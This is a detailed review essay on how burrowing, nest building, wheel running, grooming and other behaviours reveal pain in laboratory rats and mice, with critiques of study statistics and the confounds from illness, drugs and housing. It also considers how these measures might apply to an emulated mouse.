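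Cheatham and colleagues suspect that morphine worsened the inflammation, perhaps by letting more bacteria through the damaged gut wall. In a parallel experiment on walking, two of the six mice that had colitis and were given morphine died on day 7. Nesting may therefore have been a good indicator of how sick the mice were, but it was probably a misleading indicator of pain, since earlier work had found that morphine makes mice with this kind of colitis less sensitive to touch on the abdomen. The walking experiment gave a hint of the same thing. On the first day, morphine prevented the colitis from slowing the mice down, yet it did not improve nesting.

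Whether this counts against nesting depends on what we want to detect. Someone testing a new painkiller needs a measure that responds to pain and not much else. But if we are worried about an emulated mouse, we would presumably also want to know if it felt ill, so a measure that picks up any kind of distress could be quite useful.

### Wheel running

Kandasamy, Lee and Morgan (2017), in *Depression of home cage wheel running*, used running wheels to study migraine, which causes pain without visible injury. They implanted a thin tube through the skulls of female rats, let the animals recover for eight days in cages with wheels, then applied allyl isothiocyanate, the substance that makes mustard hot, to the membrane around the brain.

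A 10% solution reduced running for about three hours, and did so again when the researchers repeated the injection two and four days later. A 1% solution had no significant effect. Sumatriptan, a common migraine drug, restored some of the running if the rats got it immediately, but not if they got it 90 minutes later. The drug also helps patients less if they wait to take it. Sumatriptan did not change how much pain-free rats ran, so it probably did not restore running just by making the rats more active in general.

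The p-values in this study look somewhat too low. Kandasamy and colleagues compared late sumatriptan with salt water in groups of 8 and 7 rats, which should give 13 degrees of freedom. They report 43, the number we would get by treating three hourly values from each rat as if they came from three different rats. The other tests seem to have the same problem, which makes chance differences look significant too easily. The drop in running compared with salt water (p < 0.001) may well remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the benefit of early sumatriptan (p = 0.022) might not.

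The effect of paw inflammation on wheel running varies between experiments. Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues (2017), in *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors*, gave male mice a wheel for two hours around midday. CFA in one hind paw had no effect on running. CFA in both hind paws reduced it on day 1. Running began to recover on day 3 and matched that of the controls by day 7, but the paws remained over-sensitive to touch until day 9. The mice with the most sensitive paws did not reliably run the least (r = −0.35 in 12 mice, which could easily be chance).

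In *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions*, Pitzer, Kuner and Tappe-Theodor (2016) gave mice constant access to a running wheel from 24 hours before an injection until ten days after it. Mice injected with CFA to inflame just one hind paw ran significantly less than controls for three days. From day 4 the two groups did not differ, even though mice given the same injection remained over-sensitive to touch and heat for all nine days of testing.

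Both teams injected 20 microlitres of undiluted CFA, so the dose is unlikely to explain why they disagree. Wheel access is a more likely explanation. Mice do most of their running at night, and a mouse given a wheel for only two hours at midday may not run enough for a sore paw to matter. But Pitzer and colleagues had only six mice in each group, and Sheahan and colleagues cite another team that also found no effect of one inflamed paw on running, so the disagreement is still unresolved.

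The control mice of Pitzer and colleagues also show why a baseline can mislead. They ran less on the day after a harmless injection of salt water, then ran further each day until day 6. A mouse in pain could therefore return to its baseline distance while still running less than it would have without the pain. An experimenter with one animal and no controls would probably conclude too early that it had recovered.

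Some animals barely use a wheel. Sheahan and colleagues left out the 10% of mice that ran less than 200 metres in the first session, and Kandasamy and colleagues left out 7 of 71 rats for similar reasons. About twice that share of rats dug very little in the eight-laboratory burrowing study, although all these cut-offs are arbitrary.

### Nerve damage and running

Nerve injury hardly affected wheel running in most of these experiments. Sheahan and colleagues cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve in one leg. From day 5 to day 41, these mice ran as far as mice that had a sham operation, although the injured paw stayed over-sensitive throughout. The same laboratory had earlier let mice with this injury run at night, for either 2 or 12 hours, and also found no difference. However, Sheahan and colleagues mention a study by Pitzer's group in which mice with this injury ran less, but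 only at night.

Shepherd and colleagues found that the same kind of nerve injury made mice dig less. If both results are right, a mouse can be in enough pain to dig less and still run normally. Digging and running make different demands on the animal. Running may also dull pain, which is why Sheahan and colleagues tested their mice with inflamed paws only every other day.

In rats, nerve damage from chemotherapy can leave both running and digging unchanged. The cancer drug bortezomib causes nerve damage in a large share of patients, and it is often painful. For *Characterization of a rat model of bortezomib‐induced painful neuropathy* (2017), Duggett and Flatters gave rats four doses of the drug, based on those for patients. The rats' paws were over-sensitive to touch for up to 80 days, but their overnight running on days 4, 19 and 33 did not differ significantly from that of controls (12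 rats per group).

The time of day can't be the problem, since rats are active at night. The rats may have had tender paws but little ongoing pain, or their ongoing pain may have been too mild to stop them running. The burrowing result doesn't help much to decide between these explanations, because a study with groups of six or seven rats can easily miss a realistic drop in digging.

Changes in how an animal moves can also have nothing to do with pain. The nerve-injured mice of Sheahan and colleagues put less weight on the injured paw, probably because of weakness, since the operation cuts nerve fibres that control muscles as well as those that carry sensation. The mice also fell off a rotating rod sooner than controls, and a painkiller that made the paw less sensitive left their gait unchanged. An emulated mouse could also limp without pain, for example because a joint in its virtual leg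 is badly tuned.

### Grooming

Researchers use grooming as a sign of pain in two opposite ways. According to Aulehner and colleagues, some of the checklists observers use to assess pain in mice and rats include a loss of normal grooming. But evoked tests often count licking as evidence of pain. Duggett and Flatters put a drop of acetone on rats' paws, which cools the skin as it evaporates, and gave the highest score to rats that reacted repeatedly and licked the sole. Durst and colleagues touched the wound area with a filament and counted immediate scratching or licking as a pain response.

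Total grooming time can mislead. Suppose a mouse normally grooms its whole body for 60 minutes a night. After an injury to one paw, it grooms its coat for only 40 minutes but licks the paw for 20, so a timer that recorded only the total would show nothing unusual. The total would rise if the wound itched or stung more, and fall if the mouse felt too ill to groom or lick the paw.

A painkiller can help show whether a change in burrowing reflects pain, but it may not do so for total grooming. An effective drug should reduce wound licking and increase coat care, so the total might rise, fall or stay the same. The usual test of analgesic reversal therefore has no clear expected result. Researchers would need to record which part of the body the animal grooms and measure the two kinds of grooming separately.

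This is laborious with real animals, because someone has to watch the video or train software to do it. It should be much easier with an emulated rodent, because the simulator already has to calculate every contact between the tongue or forepaws and the rest of the virtual body, and it could save the location of each one. It would be harder to know what normal grooming looks like, because the animal's virtual fur may never get dirty.

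### Recording everything, all day

Researchers can also record the whole home cage and look for any change, rather than choosing one behaviour. Pitzer and colleagues put cages on a platform that detects vibrations and used software to classify the vibrations as climbing, grooming, rearing, walking or keeping still. They recorded the mice alone and undisturbed for 24 hours before a CFA injection and 72 hours after it. One inflamed paw changed several kinds of activity, whether the mice had previously lived alone or in groups. However, vibrations are unlikely to show which part of its body a mouse is licking, so grooming time is still ambiguous in the way described above.

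Urban and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2011, reporting that mice with inflammation or nerve injury behaved largely as usual despite their over-sensitive paws. Sheahan and colleagues cite several of these findings and mostly agree with them. In both laboratories, mice with nerve injuries walked about as much as controls in an open arena and showed no more signs of anxiety, but they were clumsier on the rotating rod. Sheahan and colleagues also found that mice with inflamed paws or nerve injuries showed normal interest in an unfamiliar mouse.

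These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in timing and type of injury. Pitzer and colleagues studied the first three days after CFA, when running also declines. Sheahan and colleagues also found reduced walking on day 2 after CFA in both paws, but walking was normal in mice they tested on day 5. Most findings of unchanged behaviour come from later days or from nerve injuries. Continuous recording may be better at detecting an effect that lasts only a few days.

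It doesn't make the cause any clearer, though. Durst and colleagues tracked their mice on video for 24 hours before and after surgery. All four groups moved less afterwards, including the one that had anaesthesia and paracetamol but no surgery. More data would not have helped an observer tell which mice had wounds, unless some other behaviour differed between the groups. Aulehner and colleagues expect machine learning to make scoring more consistent. That would help with nests and faces, which people score by judgement, but software that learns to detect inactive mice will also detect drowsy ones.

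Behaviour is easy to record in an emulation because the simulator already has the position of every joint at every moment. Researchers could search years of simulated behaviour for changes, but they would still need experiments on live animals to learn which changes accompany pain.

### Ranking the four behaviours

Burrowing has the strongest evidence, mainly because of the many experiments on rats and the drugs that restore their digging. It also does better than nesting in Aulehner and colleagues' review of surgery. The table gives the number of studies that found an effect, out of those that looked for one:

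| Comparison | Nesting, mice | Burrowing, mice | Burrowing, rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same animals before and after surgery | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Surgery against a control group | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Painkiller against no painkiller | 3 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 1 |

The evidence for burrowing in mice is a little weaker than it looks. Five of the six studies that tested a painkiller came from one research group in Switzerland, and many of the mouse studies measured how long the animal took to start digging, not how much it dug. Only 29% of the burrowing studies reported that the person measuring the result was blinded, an even lower share than for nesting. Still, painkillers improved burrowing in five of six studies but nest building in only three of seven, which favours burrowing as a sign of pain.

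Wheel running comes second. A drop in running is a reason to suspect that something is wrong. Several teams have found that inflammation reduces running, and Sheahan and colleagues cite experiments by Cobos and colleagues in which both morphine and anti-inflammatory drugs prevented the drop in mice. A sensor counts the wheel's turns, so the measurement doesn't depend on an observer's judgement. The main weakness is that running often returns to normal within days and most nerve injuries don't affect it, so normal running is poor evidence that an animal is free of pain.

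Nest building ranks third as a measure of pain, and only for mice. It responds to almost any surgery, but also to illness and some painkillers. It might rank higher as a measure of general distress. Grooming ranks last, because researchers would have to separate coat care from licking of a sore spot before they could say whether pain should increase or decrease it.

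## Why does pain reduce these behaviours, and what else does?

A rat in pain may dig less because digging hurts, because it finds digging less rewarding, or because the pain distracts it. Experiments support the first two explanations in different situations, but none described here isolates distraction. Illness, stress and drugs can also make rodents dig, build and run less. Recovery after a painkiller suggests that pain was the cause, but a lack of recovery is hard to interpret because it has many possible causes.

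### Three explanations

If movement hurts, a rat that stops digging is avoiding a kind of evoked pain. It may be comfortable while it lies still, and it should cut back most on activities that put weight on the sore part. Results from wheel running fit this fairly well. Leitl, Potter and colleagues (2014) note in *Sustained pain-related depression of behavior* that CFA in one hind paw did not reduce running in rats, whereas CFA in both hind paws reduced it for two days. A rat with only one sore hind paw can presumably keep running by shifting its weight to the other leg.

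Pain might also make activity less rewarding. Rats dig without being given a reward, so they probably find the digging itself rewarding. If pain dulls that reward, rats should also lose interest in rewards that take hardly any movement to get.

Pain may also reduce these behaviours by distracting the mouse. A mouse can't lick a sore paw and shred cotton at the same time, and pain may hold its attention even when it isn't licking. A distracted mouse should work in shorter bouts with more interruptions, but about as fast as usual between them. Weighing the gravel after an hour can't reveal this pattern, but video could.

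### Working for brain stimulation

Researchers can test the reward explanation with intracranial self-stimulation. They implant an electrode in a rat's brain, in a bundle of nerve fibres that activates the dopamine system, then let the rat press a lever to receive half-second bursts of electrical pulses. Rats press eagerly, averaging 264 bursts in ten minutes in a study by Leitl and colleagues.

The team then injected both hind paws with CFA, salt water or formalin, an irritant that also kills cells and damages nerves. CFA and formalin made the paws about equally swollen and sensitive to touch, but formalin reduced lever pressing for much longer. Rats given CFA pressed less than controls one and three hours after the injection, and did not differ from them after that. Rats given formalin pressed less during the first day and again on days 5 to 7. In a second experiment, the drop after formalin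 lasted for all 14 days of testing. Morphine on day 8 restored pressing at a dose that had no significant effect on the control rats.

To test whether the formalin rats pressed the lever less because pressing hurt, Leitl and colleagues raised it from about 4 cm to 7 cm and then 11 cm, so that the rats had to stand up and put more weight on their hind paws. If standing hurt the formalin rats, they should have fallen further behind the controls at each step. All the groups pressed less as the lever went up, but the gap between them did not change significantly (p = 0.79). This favours lost reward over painful movement as the explanation, although each group had only six rats.

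Martin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Depression of intracranial self-stimulation in male and female rats*, used lactic acid in the abdomen, which does not affect the paws. They varied the frequency of the stimulation pulses and estimated each rat's maximum rate of pressing and the frequency at which it pressed half that fast. The maximum rate should fall if pressing hurts, whereas the rat should need a higher frequency to press as fast if the stimulation has become less rewarding.

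In males, a 1.8% acid solution raised the frequency they needed but left their maximum rate unchanged, as a loss of reward would. A 5.4% solution affected both. In females, the 1.8% solution lowered only the maximum rate, so it may have made pressing harder or more painful. Martin and colleagues treat both changes as a loss of reward, which seems premature for the females. The females were also much more sensitive to the acid. Four of them got the 5.4% solution in a preliminary test, almost stopped pressing, and had not returned to normal two weeks later.

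Lost reward doesn't easily explain the burrowing results. Most of the burrowing experiments on inflamed rats used CFA, and Leitl and colleagues cite one in which a similar dose in a single paw reduced burrowing for ten days. Lever pressing recovered within hours of CFA, even with both paws inflamed. Direct stimulation of the dopamine system may be so attractive that a mild loss of reward stops a rat burrowing but not pressing the lever. If so, formalin, which reduced pressing for two weeks, should also have reduced wheel running, but it had no effect on running in another laboratory's experiment, also cited by Leitl and colleagues.

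The simplest explanation is that rats with CFA dig less mainly because digging hurts, while formalin makes rewards less attractive through an unknown mechanism that doesn't affect running. Some kinds of stress release natural opioids that act on kappa receptors and reduce dopamine. Leitl and colleagues therefore gave the formalin rats a drug that blocks these receptors, but it did not restore their pressing.

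Distraction may have reduced lever pressing early on. Rats flinch and lick their paws in the first hour after formalin, and they pressed the lever less throughout the first 50 minutes. But flinching is short-lived, so it probably doesn't explain why pressing dropped again on day 5. Distraction is still hard to rule out, because a rat could be distracted without showing any sign of it.

These explanations have different implications for welfare. A rat that burrows less because it finds nothing rewarding is probably badly off all day, while one that avoids digging because its paw hurts may feel fine when it rests. Both rats could leave the same weight of gravel in the tube.

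### Which activities go first?

An animal with less time or energy should presumably give up its less urgent activities first. It has to eat, drink and keep warm, but it could put off exploring or enlarging its burrow. Digging would then be a sensitive measure of pain, because the rat could stop with little harm. Shepherd and colleagues, however, compare burrowing with human "activities of daily living", the essential tasks that pain often makes difficult. By this reasoning, essential tasks should be among the last to go.

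Makowska and Weary (2016) provide a rough test in *The importance of burrowing, climbing and standing upright for laboratory rats*, using ageing instead of pain. They kept 30 female rats in six tall cages with 30 cm of damp soil at the bottom, and filmed them at 3, 8 and 13 months old. Rats rest more as they age, so the question was which activities they would do less.

| Behaviour, per rat per day | 3 months | 13 months |
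|---|---|---|
| Bouts of burrowing | about 30 | about 30 |
| Bouts of climbing | 76 | 7 |
| Bouts of standing upright | 178 | 73 |

The rats kept digging for 20 to 30 minutes a day, though they already had tunnels and plastic pipes to hide in and it seems they could have put off digging more. Makowska and Weary suggest that the demand for burrowing is inelastic, a term from economics for goods that people keep buying as they get poorer.

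Digging may be more urgent than it looks, since wild rats depend on their burrows for shelter and the tunnel entrances in these cages changed shape almost daily. Or the digging itself may matter to the animal. Makowska and Weary cite an experiment in which mice burrowed just as much when their earlier burrows were intact as when they were destroyed. Gerbils, however, dig much less if they get a good artificial burrow.

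The study is weaker evidence about priorities than it looks in the table. Old rats may climb less because they are weak, whatever their preferences. The observers couldn't tell individual rats apart, so the analysis rests on four to six cages, too few to rule out a moderate change in burrowing. None of the rats was known to be in pain.

If burrowing is a high priority, a rat in mild pain could keep digging in its own soil, and one that stops probably has a serious problem. A rat that spends an hour with the gravel tube in a bare cage doesn't get a home out of the work, so it may give up sooner than it would on its own burrow. Results from the tube may therefore not carry over to an animal that lives in real or simulated soil.

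### What else reduces them

**Illness.** Tang, Nierath and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing animal well-being between bile duct ligation models*, operated on 28 mice, blocking the flow of bile from the whole liver in 14 and from only the left lobe in the other 14. The mice with a partial blockage dug less at first, then recovered. Five of the mice with a full blockage became so unwell that the researchers put them down. The other nine dug significantly less in the late phase of the two-week experiment, when bile acids had built up in their blood. Wound pain can hardly explain a drop that appeared so late and only in this group. Pain from the damaged liver may have caused it, but general illness seems at least as likely a cause.

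Serious internal damage doesn't always show up in digging. Tang and colleagues tied off the artery to the left lobe as well as the duct in six mice, and only the duct in six others. About two-thirds of the lobe died in the first group, compared with less than 1% in the second, but the groups did not differ significantly in digging, weight or clinical signs of distress.

**Stress hormones.** In *Chronic corticosterone deteriorates latrine and nesting behaviours in mice*, Nomoto and Kansaku (2023) gave 18 uninjured mice drinking water containing corticosterone, the main stress hormone of rodents, for three or four weeks. These mice built worse nests than 20 controls and scattered their droppings instead of keeping to one spot. They also moved less in an open arena and had a weaker preference for sugar water, which researchers often take as signs of a depression-like state. They ate and weighed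 more than the controls, so an experimenter who relied on weight loss as a warning sign would have missed the problem.

**Low mood, anaesthesia and housing.** *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann, 2019) lists several conditions that reduce burrowing without any obvious source of pain, including anaesthesia, housing on a wire grid and mouse models of depression. Researchers also use burrowing to measure apathy in mice with a version of Parkinson's disease. Some forms of restraint reduce burrowing or wheel running even if the animal doesn't lose weight.

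Small disturbances can also affect these behaviours. Santos, Giddings and colleagues (2023), in *Climbing behavior by mice as an endpoint for preclinical assessment*, timed how long mice climbed the mesh walls of a cylinder in ten minutes. Mice given a harmless injection under the skin climbed for about 270 seconds on average, while mice injected in the abdomen with plain water, meant as a harmless control for acid, climbed for only about 190 seconds. Salt water in the abdomen had no such effect in a pilot test, so the plain water was probably the irritant. Makowska and Weary analysed only days with little or no cage cleaning or other disturbance.

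**Sedation and nausea.** Negus, Akbarali and colleagues (2023), in *Role of mu opioid receptor (MOR) agonist efficacy*, put mice in a two-compartment box with a one-inch barrier in the doorway. For 15 minutes they counted how often each mouse crossed the barrier and how many light beams it broke as it moved. High doses of the sedative diazepam reduced activity, and so did lithium chloride, which causes nausea.

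**Motor impairment.** An animal may want to dig or climb but be unable to. Makowska and Weary think this is the main reason their old rats climbed so little. Diseases of the nervous system can affect movement, motivation and pain at once. *Repeated TRPA1 Blockade Reduces Nociception and Neuroinflammation in a Relapsing–Remitting Mouse Model* scored nests in mice with a disease like multiple sclerosis, but did not treat the score as a specific measure of nociception, because nest building also reflects motivation and general neurological function.

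### Does a painkiller bring the behaviour back?

The standard way to separate pain from these other causes is to test whether an analgesic restores the behaviour. But a drug can relieve pain and slow the animal down at the same time, as opioids can in the burrowing test, and Negus and colleagues treat the outcome as the sum of the two effects.

This is why a sedative is hard to mistake for a painkiller in tests of digging or running. Sedation makes the animal do even less, whereas in the von Frey test a heavily sedated rat may leave its paw where it is, which looks like pain relief.

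Negus and colleagues tested this on mice with lactic acid in the abdomen, which made them much less active. They gave each drug 25 minutes before the acid, so strictly speaking they measured prevention, whereas the morphine in the formalin experiment reversed a drop that was already there. They also tried three of the drugs on mice with nausea from lithium chloride:

| Drug | Healthy mice | Mice in pain from acid | Mice with nausea |
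|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoprofen | No clear effect | Restored activity | Not tested |
| Morphine | High doses reduced crossings | Restored activity at 3.2 mg/kg | No benefit |
| Buprenorphine | Highest dose increased crossings | Restored activity at 0.1 mg/kg | No benefit |
| Diazepam | Medium dose increased crossings, high doses reduced activity | Made the drop worse | Not tested |
| Amphetamine | No clear effect | Restored activity | Restored activity |

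Diazepam is a particularly good check because 1 mg/kg made healthy mice cross the barrier much more often but did not increase crossing in mice in pain.

The main problem is that amphetamine, which isn't an approved painkiller for acute pain, restored activity as a painkiller would. It had no clear effect on healthy animals, probably because they were already about as active as they could be, so the usual precaution of giving them the same drug would not have exposed the problem. Only the test in mice with nausea showed that amphetamine stimulates inactive animals whatever the reason for their inactivity. A convincing reversal therefore needs a comparison with animals that are inactive for some reason other than pain.

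The brain-stimulation experiments have a similar weakness. In Martin and colleagues' study, morphine restored lever pressing in male rats, but the doses that did this most clearly also made pain-free males work for weaker stimulation. In females, morphine counteracted the acid's effect but had no significant effect without the acid, so the results in females are better evidence of pain relief than those in males.

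A painkiller's failure to restore a behaviour is harder to interpret. In the two-compartment box, fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, restored horizontal movement but not crossings. Both were measured in the same mice over the same 15 minutes, so differences in pain can't explain the result. Fentanyl on its own reduced crossings, which probably cancelled out the benefit of pain relief.

The same problem is clearer in the climbing test. Acid reduced climbing and ketoprofen prevented the drop, but neither fentanyl nor buprenorphine helped at any dose Santos and colleagues tested. Both opioids also reduce climbing in healthy mice, so someone who tested only opioids might have concluded that the acid caused no pain. To measure how sensitive climbing is to opioids, the team mixed fentanyl with naltrexone, which blocks its effects. Climbing changed at a tenth of the fentanyl-to-naltrexone ratio needed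 to change horizontal movement.

The ketoprofen result has a possible flaw, because Santos and colleagues kept only mice whose climbing had fallen by at least 20% after acid. Mice chosen for a large drop on one day will tend to show a smaller drop on another, with or without a drug. But the researchers chose the mice for the opioid tests the same way, and those mice did not recover, so selection probably doesn't explain the benefit of ketoprofen.

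A drug can also fail because the dose is too low, it is given too late, or it suits a different kind of pain, as when gabapentin was given to rats with inflammation. Deuis and colleagues recommend further behavioural tests or a full range of doses to distinguish a drug that doesn't work from one that makes the animal drowsy. A single animal would need a lot of testing, and it may recover or get worse before the testing is finished.

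### Do composite scores help?

Combining several measures should make it less likely that a researcher misses a problem. Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models*, reanalysed data from mice with four diseases. Burrowing fell reliably in all but the mice with chemical liver damage, and nest scores fell reliably in all but those with pancreatic cancer. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have missed one of the diseases.

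The team combined body weight, burrowing and a checklist of clinical signs into a single score. For each mouse, they compared the changes from baseline with the largest changes in a reference group, which had just had surgery to implant a transmitter. A score of 1 means roughly as bad as the reference group at its worst. Large changes get extra weight, so that random variation has less influence, and each mouse's result is its highest score during the experiment. To check the method, they repeated the calculation with a reference group from a second laboratory, without the checklist:

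| Condition | Score, first reference group | Score, second reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical liver damage | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Chronic pancreatitis | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Blocked bile duct | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The conditions ranked in the same order with both reference groups, which is encouraging. But whether a blocked bile duct is worse than the surgery depends on the reference group. The confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.20 with the first group and from 0.81 to 0.96 with the second. The score is therefore better for ranking conditions than for measuring how severe each one is.

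The score also can't distinguish pain from illness, because both affect every measure in it. Painkillers complicate it further, because the mice with cancer, chemical liver damage or a blocked bile duct had metamizole in their drinking water throughout, and metamizole may itself have reduced digging in the mice with leukaemia. Even so, the score could identify individual mice that were seriously unwell. Two mice with blocked bile ducts scored 1.73 and 2.52, and both had lost more than 20% of their weight. An emulated mouse would lose weight only if someone had simulated its metabolism, so weight, one of the most useful measures, might be missing.

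### Pain, or distress of any kind?

A measure that responds to nausea, fear or depression as well as pain is a poor test of a painkiller, but it is still useful to someone worried about an emulated mouse's welfare. Sedation and motor faults mislead in both cases, because a drowsy mouse or one with a weak leg may dig very little and still feel well.

The earlier colony, in which one rat in ten was in pain, shows how large the difference can be. The midpoint cut-off had a sensitivity of 76% (the share of animals in pain that it flags) and a specificity of 76% (the share of the others that it clears). For an animal that shows the sign, the probability of pain is therefore

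$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{one sign}) = \frac{0.76 \times 0.1}{0.76 \times 0.1 + 0.24 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.076}{0.292} \approx 0.26$$

The sign has raised the probability from 10% to only 26%.

Suppose the same animal also builds a poor nest, and nest scores are just as accurate. The probability would rise to 53% if errors in the two measures were independent. But the errors often have a common cause. Liver disease, for example, may make a mouse both dig less and build a worse nest.

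To put a number on this, suppose that half of the false alarms come from illness and half from chance, and that sick animals always show both signs. In a colony of 1,000, there would be 100 animals in pain and 900 without pain, of which 108 are ill. About 58 of the animals in pain would show both signs ($0.76^2 \times 100$), along with all 108 sick animals and about 15 healthy ones that were just unlucky. The probability of pain after two signs is then

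$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{two signs}) = \frac{58}{58 + 108 + 15} \approx 0.32$$

The second sign raises the probability from 26% to only 32%, assuming that the two measures miss pain independently. If every animal in pain that showed one sign also showed the other, the probability would be 38%, still well below 53%.

If the question is whether the animal is distressed at all, the 108 sick animals no longer count as false alarms. Of the animals flagged by the first sign, 63% would be in pain or ill, rising to 92% of those that also show the second. The second sign is very informative here because it rules out most of the animals that showed the first by chance. But if those 108 animals had weak legs instead of an illness, and felt fine, only 32% of the animals with both signs would be distressed.

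## Which features of the surroundings do these behaviours depend on?

A healthy rodent may also dig or build little because its surroundings give it no means or reason to. Rats need something like earth to dig in, mice build their best nests in cool air with plenty of loose material, and both species are active mainly at night. Researchers have measured many of these effects in healthy animals but have seldom tested animals in pain in more than one setting, so they know much less about which surroundings make pain easiest to detect.

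How much healthy mice dig and how much pain reduces their digging can depend on different features of the surroundings. A bright room might halve how much healthy mice dig, and pain might still reduce their digging by the same proportion. In another setting, healthy mice might dig plenty, but the digging might be so easy that a mouse with a sore paw can do it too.

### Gravel, sand and food pellets

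Rats dig sand and gravel well but do not readily clear food pellets, whereas mice do, according to experiments by Deacon and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite. A rat that ignores a tube of pellets may therefore be healthy. Most experimenters accordingly use gravel or sand for rats. Of the review's 51 comparisons between rats with painful conditions and controls, 30 used gravel, 18 used sand and only 2 used pellets. Pellets can still work for rats, though, since one study found that a nerve injury significantly reduced how many they moved.

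The choice among materials that rats do dig made no detectable difference to the effect of pain on digging (p = 0.66 across 33 comparisons). Painkillers, however, restored digging in rats tested with gravel but not in rats tested with sand, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

It would be odd if burrowing in sand revealed pain but not its relief. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gravel and sand experiments also differed in the painful condition, the drug, and the strain and sex of the rats. The mix of drug classes can't be the whole explanation, because anti-inflammatories, opioids and drugs related to gabapentin each gave better results with gravel than with sand. But the 89 drug comparisons in rats came from only 11 studies. If two or three laboratories supplied most of the sand results, their doses or their rats could easily have produced the difference.

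The laboratories in the eight-laboratory study of CFA used different gravel, so their results allow a rough comparison of grain sizes. Wodarski and colleagues noticed that CFA seemed to reduce digging more when the grains were small, but they did not test this statistically. The table averages the results from one day after the injection, weighted by the number of rats given CFA. It leaves out one study with no reported gravel size.

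| Material | Studies | Rats with CFA | Change from their baseline | Difference from control rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, under 1 mm | 1 | 10 | −740 g | −680 g |
| Gravel, 2 to 5 mm | 4 | 23 | −583 g | −631 g |
| Gravel, 4 to 8 mm | 5 | 61 | −247 g | −417 g |

Fine gravel seems to more than double the effect of CFA when rats are compared with their own baselines. When they are compared with control rats, the effect is only about 200 g larger in fine gravel than in coarse gravel, because most control groups in coarse gravel dug more than they had at baseline. Even this difference may mean little, because the four studies with fine gravel found effects ranging from about 290 g to 980 g, and all the sand results came from one laboratory.

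The amount of material could matter too, because a rat that empties the tube can't show how much more it would have dug. At Boehringer Ingelheim, pairs of strong diggers moved nearly all of the 2,500 g during training. Because of a weighing error, one study at Eli Lilly used only 2,000 g, and Wodarski and colleagues suspect this made the effect of CFA look smaller. But the same laboratory had found an even smaller effect in the same strain with the full 2,500 g.

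Shepherd and colleagues suggest that heavier material might make the test more sensitive in mice. The rat results don't support this, assuming large stones are harder to shift than small ones, but rats are much stronger than mice. Shepherd and colleagues also think their mice may have cleared the bedding so fast because they knew it from their home cage. A test of the effect of weight would therefore need materials that differ in weight but are equally familiar.

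Gravel is enough for the tube test, but an animal that lives in its burrow needs a material that holds its shape. Makowska and Weary watered their rats' soil every few days because the tunnels would have collapsed in dry soil.

### A dark place to dig

Mice empty a red tube faster than a transparent one. In a lit room, Shepherd and colleagues' mice cleared an average of 90% of the bedding from red tubes in 15 minutes, and every mouse cleared at least 81%. With transparent tubes, the average was 45%, and individual mice cleared between 8% and 76%. Rodents see red light poorly, so the inside of a red tube looks dark to them.

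The researchers then tested mice with transparent tubes at nine in the morning with the lights on, at eight in the evening with the lights off, and again the next morning. In the dark, the average rose from 76% to 87%, and the lowest individual result rose from 20% to 77%. Both changes reversed the next morning. Time of day alone can't explain the increase, because the mice dug about as much from red tubes in the morning as in the evening.

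Shepherd and colleagues conclude that mice enter the tube partly to get away from the light. Their results suggest that this is not the main motive, because the mice still removed nearly everything with the lights off. A simpler reading is that mice like to dig anyway and a brightly lit tube puts some of them off. If so, a completely dark habitat would not stop a healthy mouse from digging, but glaring light inside the burrow might.

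We don't know whether light changes how well digging reveals pain from a nerve injury, because Shepherd and colleagues used only red tubes for that experiment. Digging varied widely among healthy mice with transparent tubes, and some hardly dug at all, which would probably make a drop harder to detect. Red tubes have the opposite problem, because nearly every healthy mouse empties them. The team tested both kinds of tube with only one painful condition, a drug-induced imitation of migraine. The drug also makes rodents more averse to light, but it did not reduce digging with either tube.

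### Warmth and nest material

Laboratories usually keep mice at 20 to 24°C, which is cold for them. Below about 30°C a mouse burns extra energy to stay warm, and at room temperature it eats about 60% more than at 30°C. A nest reduces heat loss. Gaskill, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Heat or Insulation*, measured how much nest material mice would accept in place of warmth.

The researchers housed 216 mice from three common strains in single-sex groups of three. Each group had two cages joined by a plastic tube. One cage was always at 20°C and contained 0 to 10 g of paper strips, a different amount each day for six days. The other had no paper, and a water bath kept it at one of six temperatures from 20 to 35°C. The researchers used video to record each mouse's location every ten minutes, and scored the nests in both cages daily, from 1 for scattered material to 5 for a closed dome.

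The table lists the amounts of paper at which the mice clearly preferred one of the cages:

| Temperature of the cage without paper | Preferred that cage | Preferred the 20°C cage with paper |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | None | 2 to 10 g |
| 23°C | 0 g | 10 g |
| 26°C | 0 g | None |
| 29°C | 0 to 4 g | None |
| 32°C | None | 8 and 10 g |
| 35°C | None | 4 to 10 g |

The mice treated a nest and a warm cage as partial substitutes. To rest, they chose the warmer cage when the other cage held 4 g of paper or less, and the cage with the paper when it held 6 or 10 g. When they were active, neither temperature nor paper affected which cage they used. Gaskill and colleagues recommend giving mice in ordinary laboratories at least 6 g of paper, and perhaps up to 10 g.

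Many groups avoided choosing between the warm cage and the paper by carrying the paper through the tube to the warm cage, one or two strips at a time, which the researchers hadn't expected. Females did this more than males, and the strains differed considerably. C57BL/6 mice, a very common inbred strain, were the most likely to move paper (a 70% chance when the other cage was at about 27°C) and spent most of their time in the warmer cage. BALB/c mice seldom moved the paper and mostly stayed with it. CD-1 mice often moved small amounts but usually left larger amounts where they were. The CD-1 mice were also the youngest, because the team had matched the strains by weight, so age may account for part of the difference.

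Some of these mice built their nests in the other cage, so someone who scored only the cool cage might have thought they were unwell. The same mistake could happen in a virtual habitat with a warm corner. The mice built their best nests when both cages were at 20°C, so a healthy mouse in a uniformly warm habitat may build a poor nest, leaving little room for its score to fall if it is in pain.

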